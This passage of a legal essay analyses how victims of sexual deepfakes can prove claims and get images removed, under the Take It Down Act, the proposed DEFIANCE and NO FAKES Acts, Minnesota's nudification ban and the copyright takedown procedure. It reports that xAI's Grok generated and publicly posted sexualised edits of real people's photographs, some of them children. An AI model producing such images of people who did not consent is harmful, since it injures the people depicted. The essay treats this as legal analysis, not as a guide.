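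American prosecutors must also prove that the victim had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. Neither should be difficult to prove in the student's case. If she is a minor, prosecutors need not prove that she did not consent, but must instead prove that the accused meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade her, or to arouse somebody sexually. In that case English prosecutors would use the older law on indecent images of children, under which consent is generally not a defence either.

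The American offence requires publication, so a classmate who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it on his phone has not committed it. In England he would have committed an offence, as would someone who asked a friend to make the image, even if the friend never did.

It is less clear what an American defendant must know. The Act requires that he publish the forgery "knowingly", and he could argue that prosecutors must also prove he knew the victim had not consented, since American judges often read the word to cover the facts that make conduct criminal. Under English law, the test is whether he reasonably believed that she consented, and a court will consider what he did to find out. A defendant who never asked her and assumed she would find it funny has a weak defence.

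English law puts the burden on the accused only for reasonable excuse, and he must show that his excuse is more likely true than not. To protect the presumption of innocence, judges sometimes read this kind of wording as requiring the accused only to raise the issue. Either way, shifting the burden is sensible here because the accused knows about his excuse and the complainant does not.

### The first American sentence

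The student can usually prove that she did not consent by saying so and showing the clothed photograph. Proving who made the image is often harder, though the first person sentenced under the Take It Down Act was unusually easy to identify.

James Strahler of Ohio received 15 years in prison on 8 September 2026 after pleading guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. The Act allows at most two years for a forgery of an adult and three for one of a minor, so the other offences probably account for most of the sentence.

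*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) describes the evidence against Strahler. A woman told the police that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days, including threats and images of her undressing at home. Other messages contained AI-generated pictures of her having sex with several men, some of them her relatives. Strahler admitted to local police that he had sent the material. He had several accounts on a site where he posted images of his victims, and investigators flagged about 2,400 images and videos on his phone. He had also posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. He kept harassing women after his first arrest, and more of them came forward.

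None of the evidence Cole described came from an AI company. The police started with a victim who was receiving Strahler's messages, then got a confession and a phone. They would have much less evidence against a stranger who posted one image anonymously. Because Strahler pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide what the Act requires prosecutors to prove about consent or harm.

### Suing the person who made the image

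The Take It Down Act creates a criminal offence and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, but it gives the student no right to sue. Since 2022, federal law has let people sue over real intimate images disclosed without their consent. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would extend that right to deepfakes.

According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made the image, shared it, asked for and received it, or held it intending to share it. She would have to prove that she did not consent and that the defendant knew this or recklessly ignored it. Labeling the image as fake would not protect the defendant. She could claim $150,000 without proving a loss, or $250,000 if the image was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. She would have ten years to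 sue from when she discovered the image or turned 18, whichever is later. A court could let her use a pseudonym.

The fixed sum matters most because it removes the need to prove how much the image cost her. But the House had not voted by mid-November, when CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) described the bill as stalled. If the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends, supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

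For now, a victim depends on state law, which varies. California lets her sue a person who made and disclosed a sexual deepfake of her if he knew, or reasonably should have known, that she did not consent. "Should have known" is easier to prove than recklessness. A 2025 amendment also covers companies, such as web hosts, that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service operate. As with notice-and-takedown, a company's response to notice matters: a court presumes that it is knowingly helping if it keeps supplying the service for 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does.

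The DEFIANCE Act would probably do little against the maker of a general image tool. The company will argue that it did not "knowingly" make any particular picture because its model generates them automatically, much as Google and OpenAI have argued about defamatory sentences.

### The suits against xAI

The largest group of cases against a toolmaker concerns Grok. In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image generation to all users of X, who could tag the chatbot under somebody's photograph and have it post an altered version in reply. Minnesota lawmakers received an estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them of children.

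A woman from South Carolina filed a proposed class action in California on 23 January 2026. The day after she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, she found that Grok had posted a picture of her in a revealing bikini. Tech Policy Press counted eleven causes of action, including product liability, negligence, privacy and defamation. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes the four current plaintiffs. One is a man who had posted a shirtless photograph. Another, who does not appear to be an X user, learned from her father's arrest that he had allegedly used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child.

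Other plaintiffs include two families in Arkansas, a British member of parliament and the Tennessee teenagers, whose complaint now covers five children. A separate class action from August alleges that xAI trained Grok on the abusive images it had produced, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Two state attorneys general sued in November.

So far the rulings have mostly been about procedure. In July a judge in the California class action let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable. In September he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. xAI had argued that the X users among the plaintiffs accepted terms sending disputes to Texas when they clicked "Got it" on a notice. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of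 Elon Musk's children, filed a similar suit in New York. A judge there ordered it moved to Texas and in July refused to delay the transfer, and xAI has sued her for filing in New York. A victim with little money who must litigate in a distant state may give up before anyone looks at the evidence.

If the cases reach a jury, the plaintiffs will have to prove several things about the tool. The easiest to prove is that Grok made the picture, at least where it posted the result publicly under its own name. They must also prove that xAI was careless or that the design was defective, usually by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. The January complaint alleges that Google and OpenAI filter sexual and abusive content out of their training data and that xAI does not, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. It also alleges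 that Grok could not have produced the deepfakes if xAI had done such filtering.

That claim looks too strong. A model could learn to draw a woman in a bikini from ordinary holiday photographs, so filtering out pornography might not have prevented the lead plaintiff's image. A rule against undressing real people in uploaded photographs would be a better candidate for the safer design. xAI restricted the feature on 8 January, which suggests it could have done so earlier. But American evidence rules generally bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove a product was defective, though plaintiffs may use it to show the fix was feasible if the company denies that.

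The plaintiffs may find it easier to prove that xAI knew about the danger. Citing press reports, lawyers for Minnesota say that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed Grok's "Spicy" mode as a risk when it prepared to sell shares and set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. xAI can still raise Section 230 as a defense, as Miller expects it to in the Tennessee case, although Grok composed the pictures itself.

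### Minnesota puts the duty on the toolmaker

Minnesota's legislature has tried to remove most of these questions. *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on 1 August 2026, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting a user "nudify" an image. To nudify means to create an image that shows an intimate part not shown in the original and is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to the identifiable individual. The law exempts software that requires a user's own substantial technical or artistic skill.

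The victim can sue the provider for punitive damages, lawyers' fees and up to three times her actual damages. She does not have to prove that she refused consent, or that the provider knew about the image or was careless. The attorney general can also seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The statute does not change Section 230, so a provider could still use it as a defence.

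xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 4 September. A company that asks a court to suspend a law before trial has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and Frank thought that waiting almost three months to sue suggested the opposite. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), he also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". He left the constitutional question open.

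On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026), so it is unclear whether the judges think the law is unconstitutional or only disagreed with Frank about harm and delay.

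The burden of proof also matters in xAI's constitutional challenge. If the courts decide that the law restricts speech because of its content, the state must prove that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. If they decide that the law only regulates what a tool does, the state faces an easier test. But because xAI is attacking the whole law, it must also show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office points out that xAI gave detailed figures for unlawful use of Grok but none for the lawful images it says the ban would suppress. Here, unusually, the company that holds the records also has the burden of proof, so its lack of figures counts against it.

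The best argument against the law is that it covers too much. Masnick, the editor of the technology site Techdirt, detests nudification apps but calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad". Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, compares it with Minnesota's earlier law on sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020, relying on limits that the new law lacks. The earlier law applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent and knew, or should have known, that the subject expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, for purposes such as medicine, journalism and science.

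xAI adds that Minnesota defines intimate parts broadly enough to catch pictures of shirtless men, and that there is no exception for satire or consenting adults. It also objects to liability without proof of knowledge, and calculates that 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion in penalties.

The state reasonably argues that a swimmer who posts a picture of himself in trunks has chosen to show that much of his body, whereas a man in a suit has not. It also argues that parody is exempt because nobody would take it for real, and that anyone who wants a realistic image of a shirtless politician can make one in Photoshop. Its argument on consent is weaker. The state suggests that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, but that does not help a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction, which the law would forbid an AI tool to show her.

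Minnesota could fix much of this by making consent a defence that providers must prove, instead of leaving consent out. The student would still not have to prove that they had not consented, and a clinic's software could ask patients to confirm their identity and agree. Providers would also have a reason to keep records of consent, which many now lack. A study given to legislators found that fewer than half of nudification apps asked whether the person pictured had consented. However, a box that any user can tick should not be enough proof.

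### Should toolmakers pay because users can't?

In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) propose an approach similar to Minnesota's for the ordinary courts. They argue that users are hard to identify and usually "judgment proof", while Section 230 protects the platforms where the images spread. That leaves the companies that build the tools, which profit from the technology and are best placed to change it. In their view, courts should therefore treat a tool that allows easy, anonymous and untraceable sexual deepfakes of identifiable people as a defective product. Victims could claim either compensation for their harm or the company's profits from it. Claiming the profits would help a victim who can't put a figure on her distress, although she would need the company's accounts to work out the sum.

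The evidence on whether victims can identify the perpetrator is mixed. An official of RAINN, a US organisation against sexual violence, told Minnesota's legislators that more than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is. But the three women who testified to them all knew. He was a trusted friend who had made images of more than 80 women, in at least one case using family photographs from a private Facebook account. Schoolgirls who find deepfakes of themselves often suspect classmates, Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues acknowledge, but schools and police seldom identify the culprits. Victims who know the culprit are probably more likely to testify or sue, so public cases may make identification look easier than it is.

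Some toolmakers can identify users, or at least their accounts. In its complaint against Minnesota, xAI reported that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that 244 arrests had followed. That is roughly one arrest for every 200 suspended accounts, though the true rate may be higher because one person can hold several accounts and investigations take time. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July xAI also sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. So users are often hard for victims to identify but easier for the company. This supports making companies disclose their records at least as much as it supports making them pay.

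Anonymity is also a problem for the proposal. If nobody knows who made an image, nobody may know which tool made it either, and the victim cannot sue a toolmaker without identifying it. Grok's public replies are an exception because they carried its name. A picture that appears on a pornography site with no record of its origin could have come from dozens of apps, or from an openly published model on someone's laptop.

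The argument that toolmakers have the money to compensate victims is stronger. A classmate is unlikely to have $150,000, and Strahler will be in prison, but a company that has set aside half a billion dollars can pay. However, many of the worst tools are small sites that exist only to make fake nude images of people. Sixteen of them received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to material RAINN sent to legislators. Their owners may be abroad, anonymous or as short of money as the students who use them. Toolmaker liability therefore works poorly against these sites and best against large companies with a reputation to protect.

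Even so, the proposal is sound for a company like xAI. xAI can prevent thousands of images with one change, and it has admitted that it can switch off the editing feature selectively. Each victim can do little except stay off the internet, and even that did not protect the woman whose father allegedly altered her childhood pictures. xAI is therefore the cheapest cost avoider under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, whether or not the classmate can also be found. However, Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues are too confident when they write that these companies "are not protected under Section 230", because the courts have yet to settle that.

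### What the student has to prove

Suppose the student is an adult American and has a link to the image, a screenshot of it and the clothed photograph used to make it. The table sets out what she would have to prove in a civil case.

| Point | Against the classmate, if the DEFIANCE Act passes | Against the toolmaker, under ordinary tort law | Against the toolmaker, under Minnesota's law (on hold) |
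|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what made the image | He made, shared or requested it | This company's tool made it | This company's tool made it |
| Consent | She did not consent | Depends on the claim, but her consent would usually defeat it | Nothing |
| Knowledge or fault | He knew she had not consented, or recklessly ignored it | The company was careless, or a safer design was available | Nothing |
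| Causation | Nothing, if she claims the fixed sum | The safeguard would have stopped this image | The violation caused the damage she claims |
| Loss | Nothing, if she claims the fixed sum | Her distress and any financial loss | Actual damages, which the court can triple |

Her case against the classmate depends almost entirely on authorship. If he never asked her, he cannot plausibly claim he thought she had agreed. But he can claim that somebody else used his account, or that he only received the picture from a friend. His phone would probably settle the matter. The police can seize it, but she has to ask a court to order him to hand it over. If he has already been convicted, she may be able to rely on the conviction instead.

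If she sues the toolmaker, she faces the same problem as in a suit against the classmate, and others. In an ordinary negligence claim, she must show that the company owed her a duty to avoid emotional harm, which Ramakrishnan notes is narrow, and find an expert to explain what a better tool would have refused. The company will argue that the classmate is to blame for breaking its rules. Minnesota's law would spare her nearly all of this if the courts uphold it, but she would still have to show that the image came from the tool.

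Her best first step may therefore be to sue the classmate and use that case to demand the toolmaker's records. A log showing that his account uploaded her photograph and asked for it without clothes would prove that he made the image and, in a claim against the company, that its tool produced it. If he ran a model on his own computer, any such log would exist only there, and her chances would depend on whether he deleted the files before anyone asked for them.

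## Notice-and-takedown: the procedures and how they perform when measured

A student who cannot prove which classmate made a sexual deepfake of her can still get it removed through notice-and-takedown. American law has two such procedures, one for copyright, dating from 1998, and one for intimate images, which took effect in May 2026. They treat the uploader very differently and have different consequences for a host that does nothing.

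### The copyright procedure

Section 512 of the US copyright statute, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), gives a safe harbour to hosts that respond properly to reports. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps. If a fan uploads the illustrator's drawing to an image-sharing site, the illustrator's notice must identify the drawing and the page, include her contact details and signature, and state that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. The only thing she declares under penalty of perjury is that she owns the copyright or acts for the owner. She doesn't need a lawyer or a copyright registration.

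The host must then remove the drawing "expeditiously", which means faster for a large company than for a small one, and tell the uploader. The uploader can reply with a counter-notice in which he gives his name, address and telephone number, states under penalty of perjury that he believes the removal was a mistake, and accepts that the illustrator can sue him in federal court. The host then puts the drawing back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the illustrator reports that she has filed a lawsuit.

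Nobody weighs any evidence during this exchange. The material stays down on the illustrator's statement alone unless the uploader answers. If he does, it goes back up on his statement unless she sues. She bears the burden of persuasion only if the dispute reaches a court, and for an American work she needs a registration before she can sue. Registration often takes longer than 14 business days unless she pays extra for a quick decision, so the procedure favours an uploader who is willing to sign a counter-notice.

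A person who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing has to pay the damages and legal fees of the user or host. This penalty is hard to obtain because the misrepresentation must be knowing. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), a case about a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the Ninth Circuit held that a sender must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that a sincere belief that the material infringes is enough even if it is wrong. The uploader therefore has to prove what the sender believed, much as a public figure suing for defamation has to prove what the publisher believed.

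The procedure can also sometimes help the student. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so the Copyright Office tells people they probably can't send a notice about a picture someone else took of them. But if the classmate altered a selfie, the deepfake reproduces part of a photograph whose copyright she owns. She could then ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena ordering the host to identify the uploader, which might give her the evidence she needs to prove that the classmate made the deepfake.

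### The Take It Down Act's 48 hours

For intimate images, Congress replaced the optional safe harbour with a duty. Section 3 of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, or from someone she authorises. The request must be written and signed, and must include her contact details, information that helps the platform find the image, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform judge this. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

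The Act gives the uploader no right to file a counter-notice and does not require the platform to tell him about the removal. It does not penalize false requests. A platform is not liable for removing an image in good faith, based on circumstances that make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image later proves to be lawful. An adult performer whose own video is removed after a malicious request therefore has to rely on whatever appeals the platform chooses to offer.

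| Step | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send it | Copyright owner or agent | Person pictured, or someone she authorises |
| What the sender states | Good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised; under penalty of perjury, only that she is the owner or agent | Good-faith belief that the image is not consensual |
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Copies | The ones she helps the host to locate | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
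| Uploader's reply | Counter-notice; the host restores the material unless she sues | None |
| False report | Sender pays damages if the other side proves she knew | No penalty |
| If the host does nothing | It may lose its safe harbour, and the owner has to prove her claim in court | The Federal Trade Commission has to show that it did not reasonably comply |
| Identifying the uploader | Subpoena from a court clerk | No provision |

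The Act's removal rule is wider in one respect than its criminal offence, which covers fakes only if they look real. The removal rule applies to any "intimate visual depiction" that includes a depiction of the person, so a clumsy fake arguably qualifies. But the definition, which the Act takes from a 2022 statute, is limited to things such as exposed genitals, female nipples and sexual acts, so the woman from South Carolina whom Grok showed in a revealing bikini probably could not use the procedure.

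Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce the removal rule. It can seek up to $53,088 per violation, none of which compensates the victim. To win penalties, it has to show that the company knew, or should have known, that the law prohibited its conduct. In *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC tells platforms that they "should be prepared to demonstrate compliance". The burden of persuasion stays with the agency, but a platform that kept no records would have a harder time in an investigation.

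A platform that considered only these costs would have a reason to remove too much. Suppose it thinks a request has a one-in-twenty chance of being valid, and that ignoring a valid request always brings the full penalty. Leaving the picture up then costs it $2,654 on average, while removing it costs almost nothing. The incentive reverses if the agency rarely acts. If the agency penalised one ignored request in 10,000, ignoring even a request that was certainly valid would cost about $5 on average, which may be less than paying somebody to look at it. Platforms' behaviour under the statute therefore depends heavily on how often the agency brings a case.

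### Which services must respond, and whether an image generator is one

The copyright safe harbour is available to internet access providers, services that store temporary copies, hosts of users' material, and search engines. The Take It Down Act applies to a service open to the public that either mainly provides a forum for user-generated content, or publishes, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. It excludes broadband providers, email, and sites consisting mainly of material the operator selected, such as a newspaper with a comments page. Under FTC guidance for businesses, messaging and gaming services are covered, and people without an account must also be able to send requests.

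An image generator that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it does not fit this definition well. Its developer can say that it provides a tool, not a forum, and that making such images is not its regular business. The regular-business argument is much weaker for a "nudify" site. The FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies offering such tools because they appeared to be breaking the Act. The letter template, dated 20 May (FTC, 2026), says that staff have "reason to believe" the site is a covered platform, but that the letter is not a formal determination.

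According to the letters, the sites have no process for removing images that appear on them. This complaint makes sense for a site with a public gallery, but it is less useful against one that sends the picture to the customer and deletes its own copy, because that site could set up a request form and never have anything to remove. The Act covers images "published on" a platform, and sending a picture privately to one customer may not count as publishing it.

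Takedown rules cover Grok when it posts an altered photograph in reply to a user on X, because the picture is then on a social network and X has to remove it on request, regardless of who made it. If the same user asks for the same picture in a private chat, the student pictured has no URL to report and will probably not know the picture exists.

Copyright notices have the same limitation. The illustrator can report a copy of her drawing that a stranger posts, but when a model returns the drawing to a single user, she has no stored item to identify in a notice. The safe harbour for hosts is also unlikely to protect a developer for its model's answers, because it covers material that users store on the service.

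### How many notices are wrong

The most thorough measurement of copyright notices, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), is now ten years old. The researchers took a random sample of more than 1,800 requests from over 108 million sent during six months of 2013. Nearly all of them asked Google's search engine to remove a link, and software had produced most of them. The researchers compared the requests with the pages they targeted. In about 4 per cent of cases, the page plainly did not contain the work in question, which would be about 4.5 million requests in the whole set. Nearly a third of the requests raised a question about their validity, for example because they described the material too vaguely or the use might have been fair.

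The smaller figure is the better estimate of outright error, because many of the questionable requests probably concerned real infringement. Neither figure is a rate of wrongful removal, since Google rejected some requests. But the companies the researchers interviewed reported very few counter-notices, so the procedure's main check on error was rarely used. Few uploaders, even those in the right, will give their home address to a film studio's lawyers to get a link restored.

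A second sample, of requests to Google's image search, may be closer to the cases that matter here because most came from individuals and small businesses. About 70 per cent of the requests raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of the sample, but the share was still more than a third without that person's requests. Individuals who rarely send notices seem to get a larger share of them wrong than companies that send millions.

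This finding is probably less worrying for the Take It Down procedure, although everyone who uses it is an individual or acts for one. A woman asking a platform to remove a naked picture of herself is unlikely to be wrong about who it shows or whether she agreed. Malicious requests are the greater danger, and no one seems to have counted them. By Kaplow's reasoning, a weak standard of proof is easier to accept for nude pictures than for other kinds of speech.

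### The same pictures, reported in two ways

Qiwei and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested whether the legal basis of a report changes what a platform does. They generated nude images of women who do not exist and posted 50 of them on X. They reported 25 as copyright violations and the other 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

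The sample is small, but the gap is too large for chance. If X had been removing even 11 per cent of the pictures people reported as non-consensual, it would have left all 25 up only about one time in twenty. Copyright was also the weaker claim, because American law generally gives no copyright in a picture that a machine generated without a human author. X may therefore have removed 25 images to enforce a right that did not exist.

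The obvious explanation is that X could lose its safe harbour by ignoring a copyright notice, while ignoring the other kind of report had no legal consequence in 2024. Alternatively, X's staff may have found consent harder to judge, since X allows consensual nudity and a report does not prove that a picture lacks consent. But X did not hesitate to act on copyright notices, which do not prove ownership either. The experiment covered one platform and had no real victims, so it is poor evidence about other platforms such as Instagram, or about reports that come with a police reference number.

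The 48-hour rule now gives the second kind of report legal force. If liability explains the gap, the gap on X should have closed since 19 May 2026. Nobody seems to have published an audit testing this, although the researchers' method would be easy to repeat.

Forty-eight hours may also be too long. If half of a picture's remaining audience sees it every 12 hours (an invented rate), about 94 per cent of the views happen in the first 48 hours. Removal after 25 hours, the slowest in the copyright group, would prevent about a quarter of the views. If the student discovers the picture a day after the classmate posts it, and the platform then takes the full 48 hours, removal would prevent less than 2 per cent. Removal still matters because old pictures can resurface when an employer searches for her name, but it does little to stop her whole school from seeing the picture in the first week.

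### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline, including Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X. When enforcement began on 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report a platform that ignored a valid request or has no request process. The warning letters to the nudify companies gave them 48 hours to contact the agency about their plans to comply. Besides threatening penalties, the letters are useful as evidence, because a company that carries on after receiving one will find it difficult to argue that it did not know the rule.

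The agency's announcements give no complaint figures or removal times, and its public enforcement so far seems to have consisted of letters. Before the deadline, CyberScoop (2026) reported that experts doubted whether the FTC had the resources for this work or would prioritize it. In September the agency was still explaining the basics to victims in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026).

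The useful part of the FTC's guidance for the student is its advice on records. The agency says platforms should give each request an identifying number and tell the person who sent it whether they removed the picture and, if not, why. With that number and a screenshot taken two days later, she can show that a platform missed the deadline, which is all she has to contribute. Without the number, the platform can say the request never arrived or concerned another picture. Tracking numbers are the agency's advice, and the Act itself does not mention them.

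The size of a penalty also depends on what counts as one violation. If a platform ignores 100 valid requests and each counts separately, the maximum penalty is about $5.3 million. That would ruin a small nudify site, assuming the agency could find its owner, but it would be negligible for Meta.

### What *Cox v. Sony* did to the copyright notice

The effect of an illustrator's takedown notice depends on what happens to a host that ignores it. Lower courts used to hold a company liable for a user's infringement if the company knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. A notice that identified the drawing and the page where it appeared was strong evidence that the host knew.

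In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, music companies sent it 163,148 notices about connections used for piracy. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but according to Sony it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox answered that its warnings had stopped 98 per cent of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion for infringement of 10,017 works.

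All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that the provider must have intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough. Sony objected that the safe harbour would be pointless if providers faced no liability without it. Thomas replied that the DMCA only created defences, and states that failing to qualify for one does not count against a provider.

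Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Cox's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the provision would do nothing under such a rule. Sotomayor is probably right about access providers, which can now ignore notices with little risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress could monitor whether companies stop complying and, if they do, make the DMCA's requirements compulsory in some cases.

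The position of hosts is less certain because, unlike Cox, which could not see or delete what its subscribers copied, an image-sharing site can delete the illustrator's drawing in seconds. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, a law review article, predicts that hosts will argue that even a specific notice does not prove intent. X made a similar argument against a group of music publishers, who ended their suit in July 2026. According to Complete Music Update's *As the music publishers drop their big copyright lawsuit against X* (2026), the terms are unknown and the *Cox* ruling had left the publishers' case quite weak.

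The photographer Michael Grecco has done better against the same company. His firm alleges that it sent Twitter more than 100 notices and that Twitter did nothing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that a California judge let all his claims proceed less than a week after the *Cox* ruling. The judge noted that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, and also accepted that Twitter had actively displayed the photographs by ignoring the notices. That would make Twitter a direct infringer, so Grecco would not have to prove intent. Goldman's *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026) argues that this reasoning should fail. Direct infringement normally requires a deliberate act by the company, but this theory treats passive storage as a deliberate act once someone else sends a notice. In the publishers' case, a judge had already held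 in 2024 that X was not directly liable for its users' videos.

Goldman seems to read the precedents correctly, but the result in *Grecco* is easier to defend as policy, because a host that has received a hundred specific notices can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else. But the ruling is an early one, and an illustrator with a $2,000 loss should not count on it. She can still use an older theory, vicarious liability, if the host profits directly from the infringement and could stop it. *Cox* did not change that rule, but a site that earns the same from every picture will deny that it profited from hers.

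Most large hosts will probably keep removing what people report. White & Case's *The Cox effect* advises e-commerce platforms to keep strong takedown systems, because claimants may ask courts to infer intent from ordinary services. Foreign laws also require large platforms to act. A small host with no business abroad has much less reason to respond to reports.

The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for infringement by their users. Frankfurt Kurnit describes an exception in which authors suing the chip maker Nvidia survived a motion to dismiss by focusing on scripts that allegedly only downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. A general image model has many lawful uses, so the illustrator would do better to argue, as GEMA did in Munich, that the company itself made the copy. *Cox* does not affect the Take It Down Act,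 because the Act imposes its duty directly on the platform.

### The NO FAKES Act

A bill in Congress would extend takedown from intimate pictures to any realistic fake of a person. The NO FAKES Act of 2026, introduced by senators in May, would give everyone an exclusive federal right to authorise highly realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or appearance, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). The right would last for up to 70 years after death. It would cover a cloned voice and the bikini picture that the Take It Down Act probably misses, but not the false claim that the citizen had been convicted, because that is only text.

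The bill would also let the person depicted sue. An individual who makes or shares a fake without permission could owe $5,000 per work, and an online service that does not comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. A service that ignored 100 reported fakes could therefore owe $75 million, about 14 times the Take It Down maximum for 100 ignored requests, and the money would go to the people depicted. The claimant would have to prove that the fake shows her, that she did not authorise it and, if she sues a platform, that the platform knew, which a notice would normally establish.

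The bill would also require services to match digital fingerprints, codes computed from a file, so that other uploads of a reported fake come down without a new notice each time. The Take It Down Act, by contrast, requires platforms to act only on known identical copies. The bill's 2025 version imposed liability for a tool only if its maker had designed it mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of particular people, so it was not aimed at general image tools.

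The bill's breadth makes it hard to apply. A moderator can usually recognise a naked picture, but has to understand the joke to know whether a fake video of a senator is satire. The 2025 version exempted news, commentary and satire, so a host would have to decide whether an exemption applied, risking a six-figure penalty if it wrongly left a video up but only an annoyed user if it wrongly took one down. Requiring automatic matching would make this worse, because a fingerprint identifies the same clip whether a fraudster posted it or a journalist is using it to expose the fraud.

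The Senate Judiciary Committee scheduled a vote on the bill for 18 June 2026. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports the approval of what is almost certainly this bill, though its summary does not name it. Some senators raised First Amendment concerns and said they expected to resolve them before a vote of the full Senate. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

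### Reposts, private images and the model

Critics of notice-and-takedown say that it suits uploaded material but cannot reach reposts, private images or the model that produced them. It does reach some reposts, because the student does not have to report each identical copy on the platform that received the request. The FTC's guidance says platforms must find and remove duplicates within 48 hours. The Act is less strict, since it mentions only reasonable efforts and copies the platform knows about, and a platform could argue that a copy it has not looked for is not "known".

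What counts as identical depends on the matching technology. A simple hash, a short code that represents a file, changes completely if somebody alters one pixel. Perceptual hashes are designed to match a picture even after resizing and light editing, but they sometimes match different pictures that look alike. Since the Act covers only identical copies, the student may have to report the picture again if a classmate crops it before reposting it.

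Other platforms have no duty to act until the victim writes to them. The FTC encourages, but does not require, companies to share hashes through StopNCII.org for adults or a similar service run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for minors. In a hypothetical case where a picture is on ten sites and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of removing it after a request, the chance that all ten remove it is about 35 per cent. Foreign sites that specialise in such material would do far worse.

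The criticism is stronger for images shared privately. The Act may cover a copy in a group chat, because the FTC counts messages, but the student will not know about it unless somebody in the group tells them, and a service with end-to-end encryption cannot search for the other copies. A takedown request cannot remove a picture that stays on the classmate's phone. The citizen is worse off than the student, because American law has no takedown procedure for defamation.

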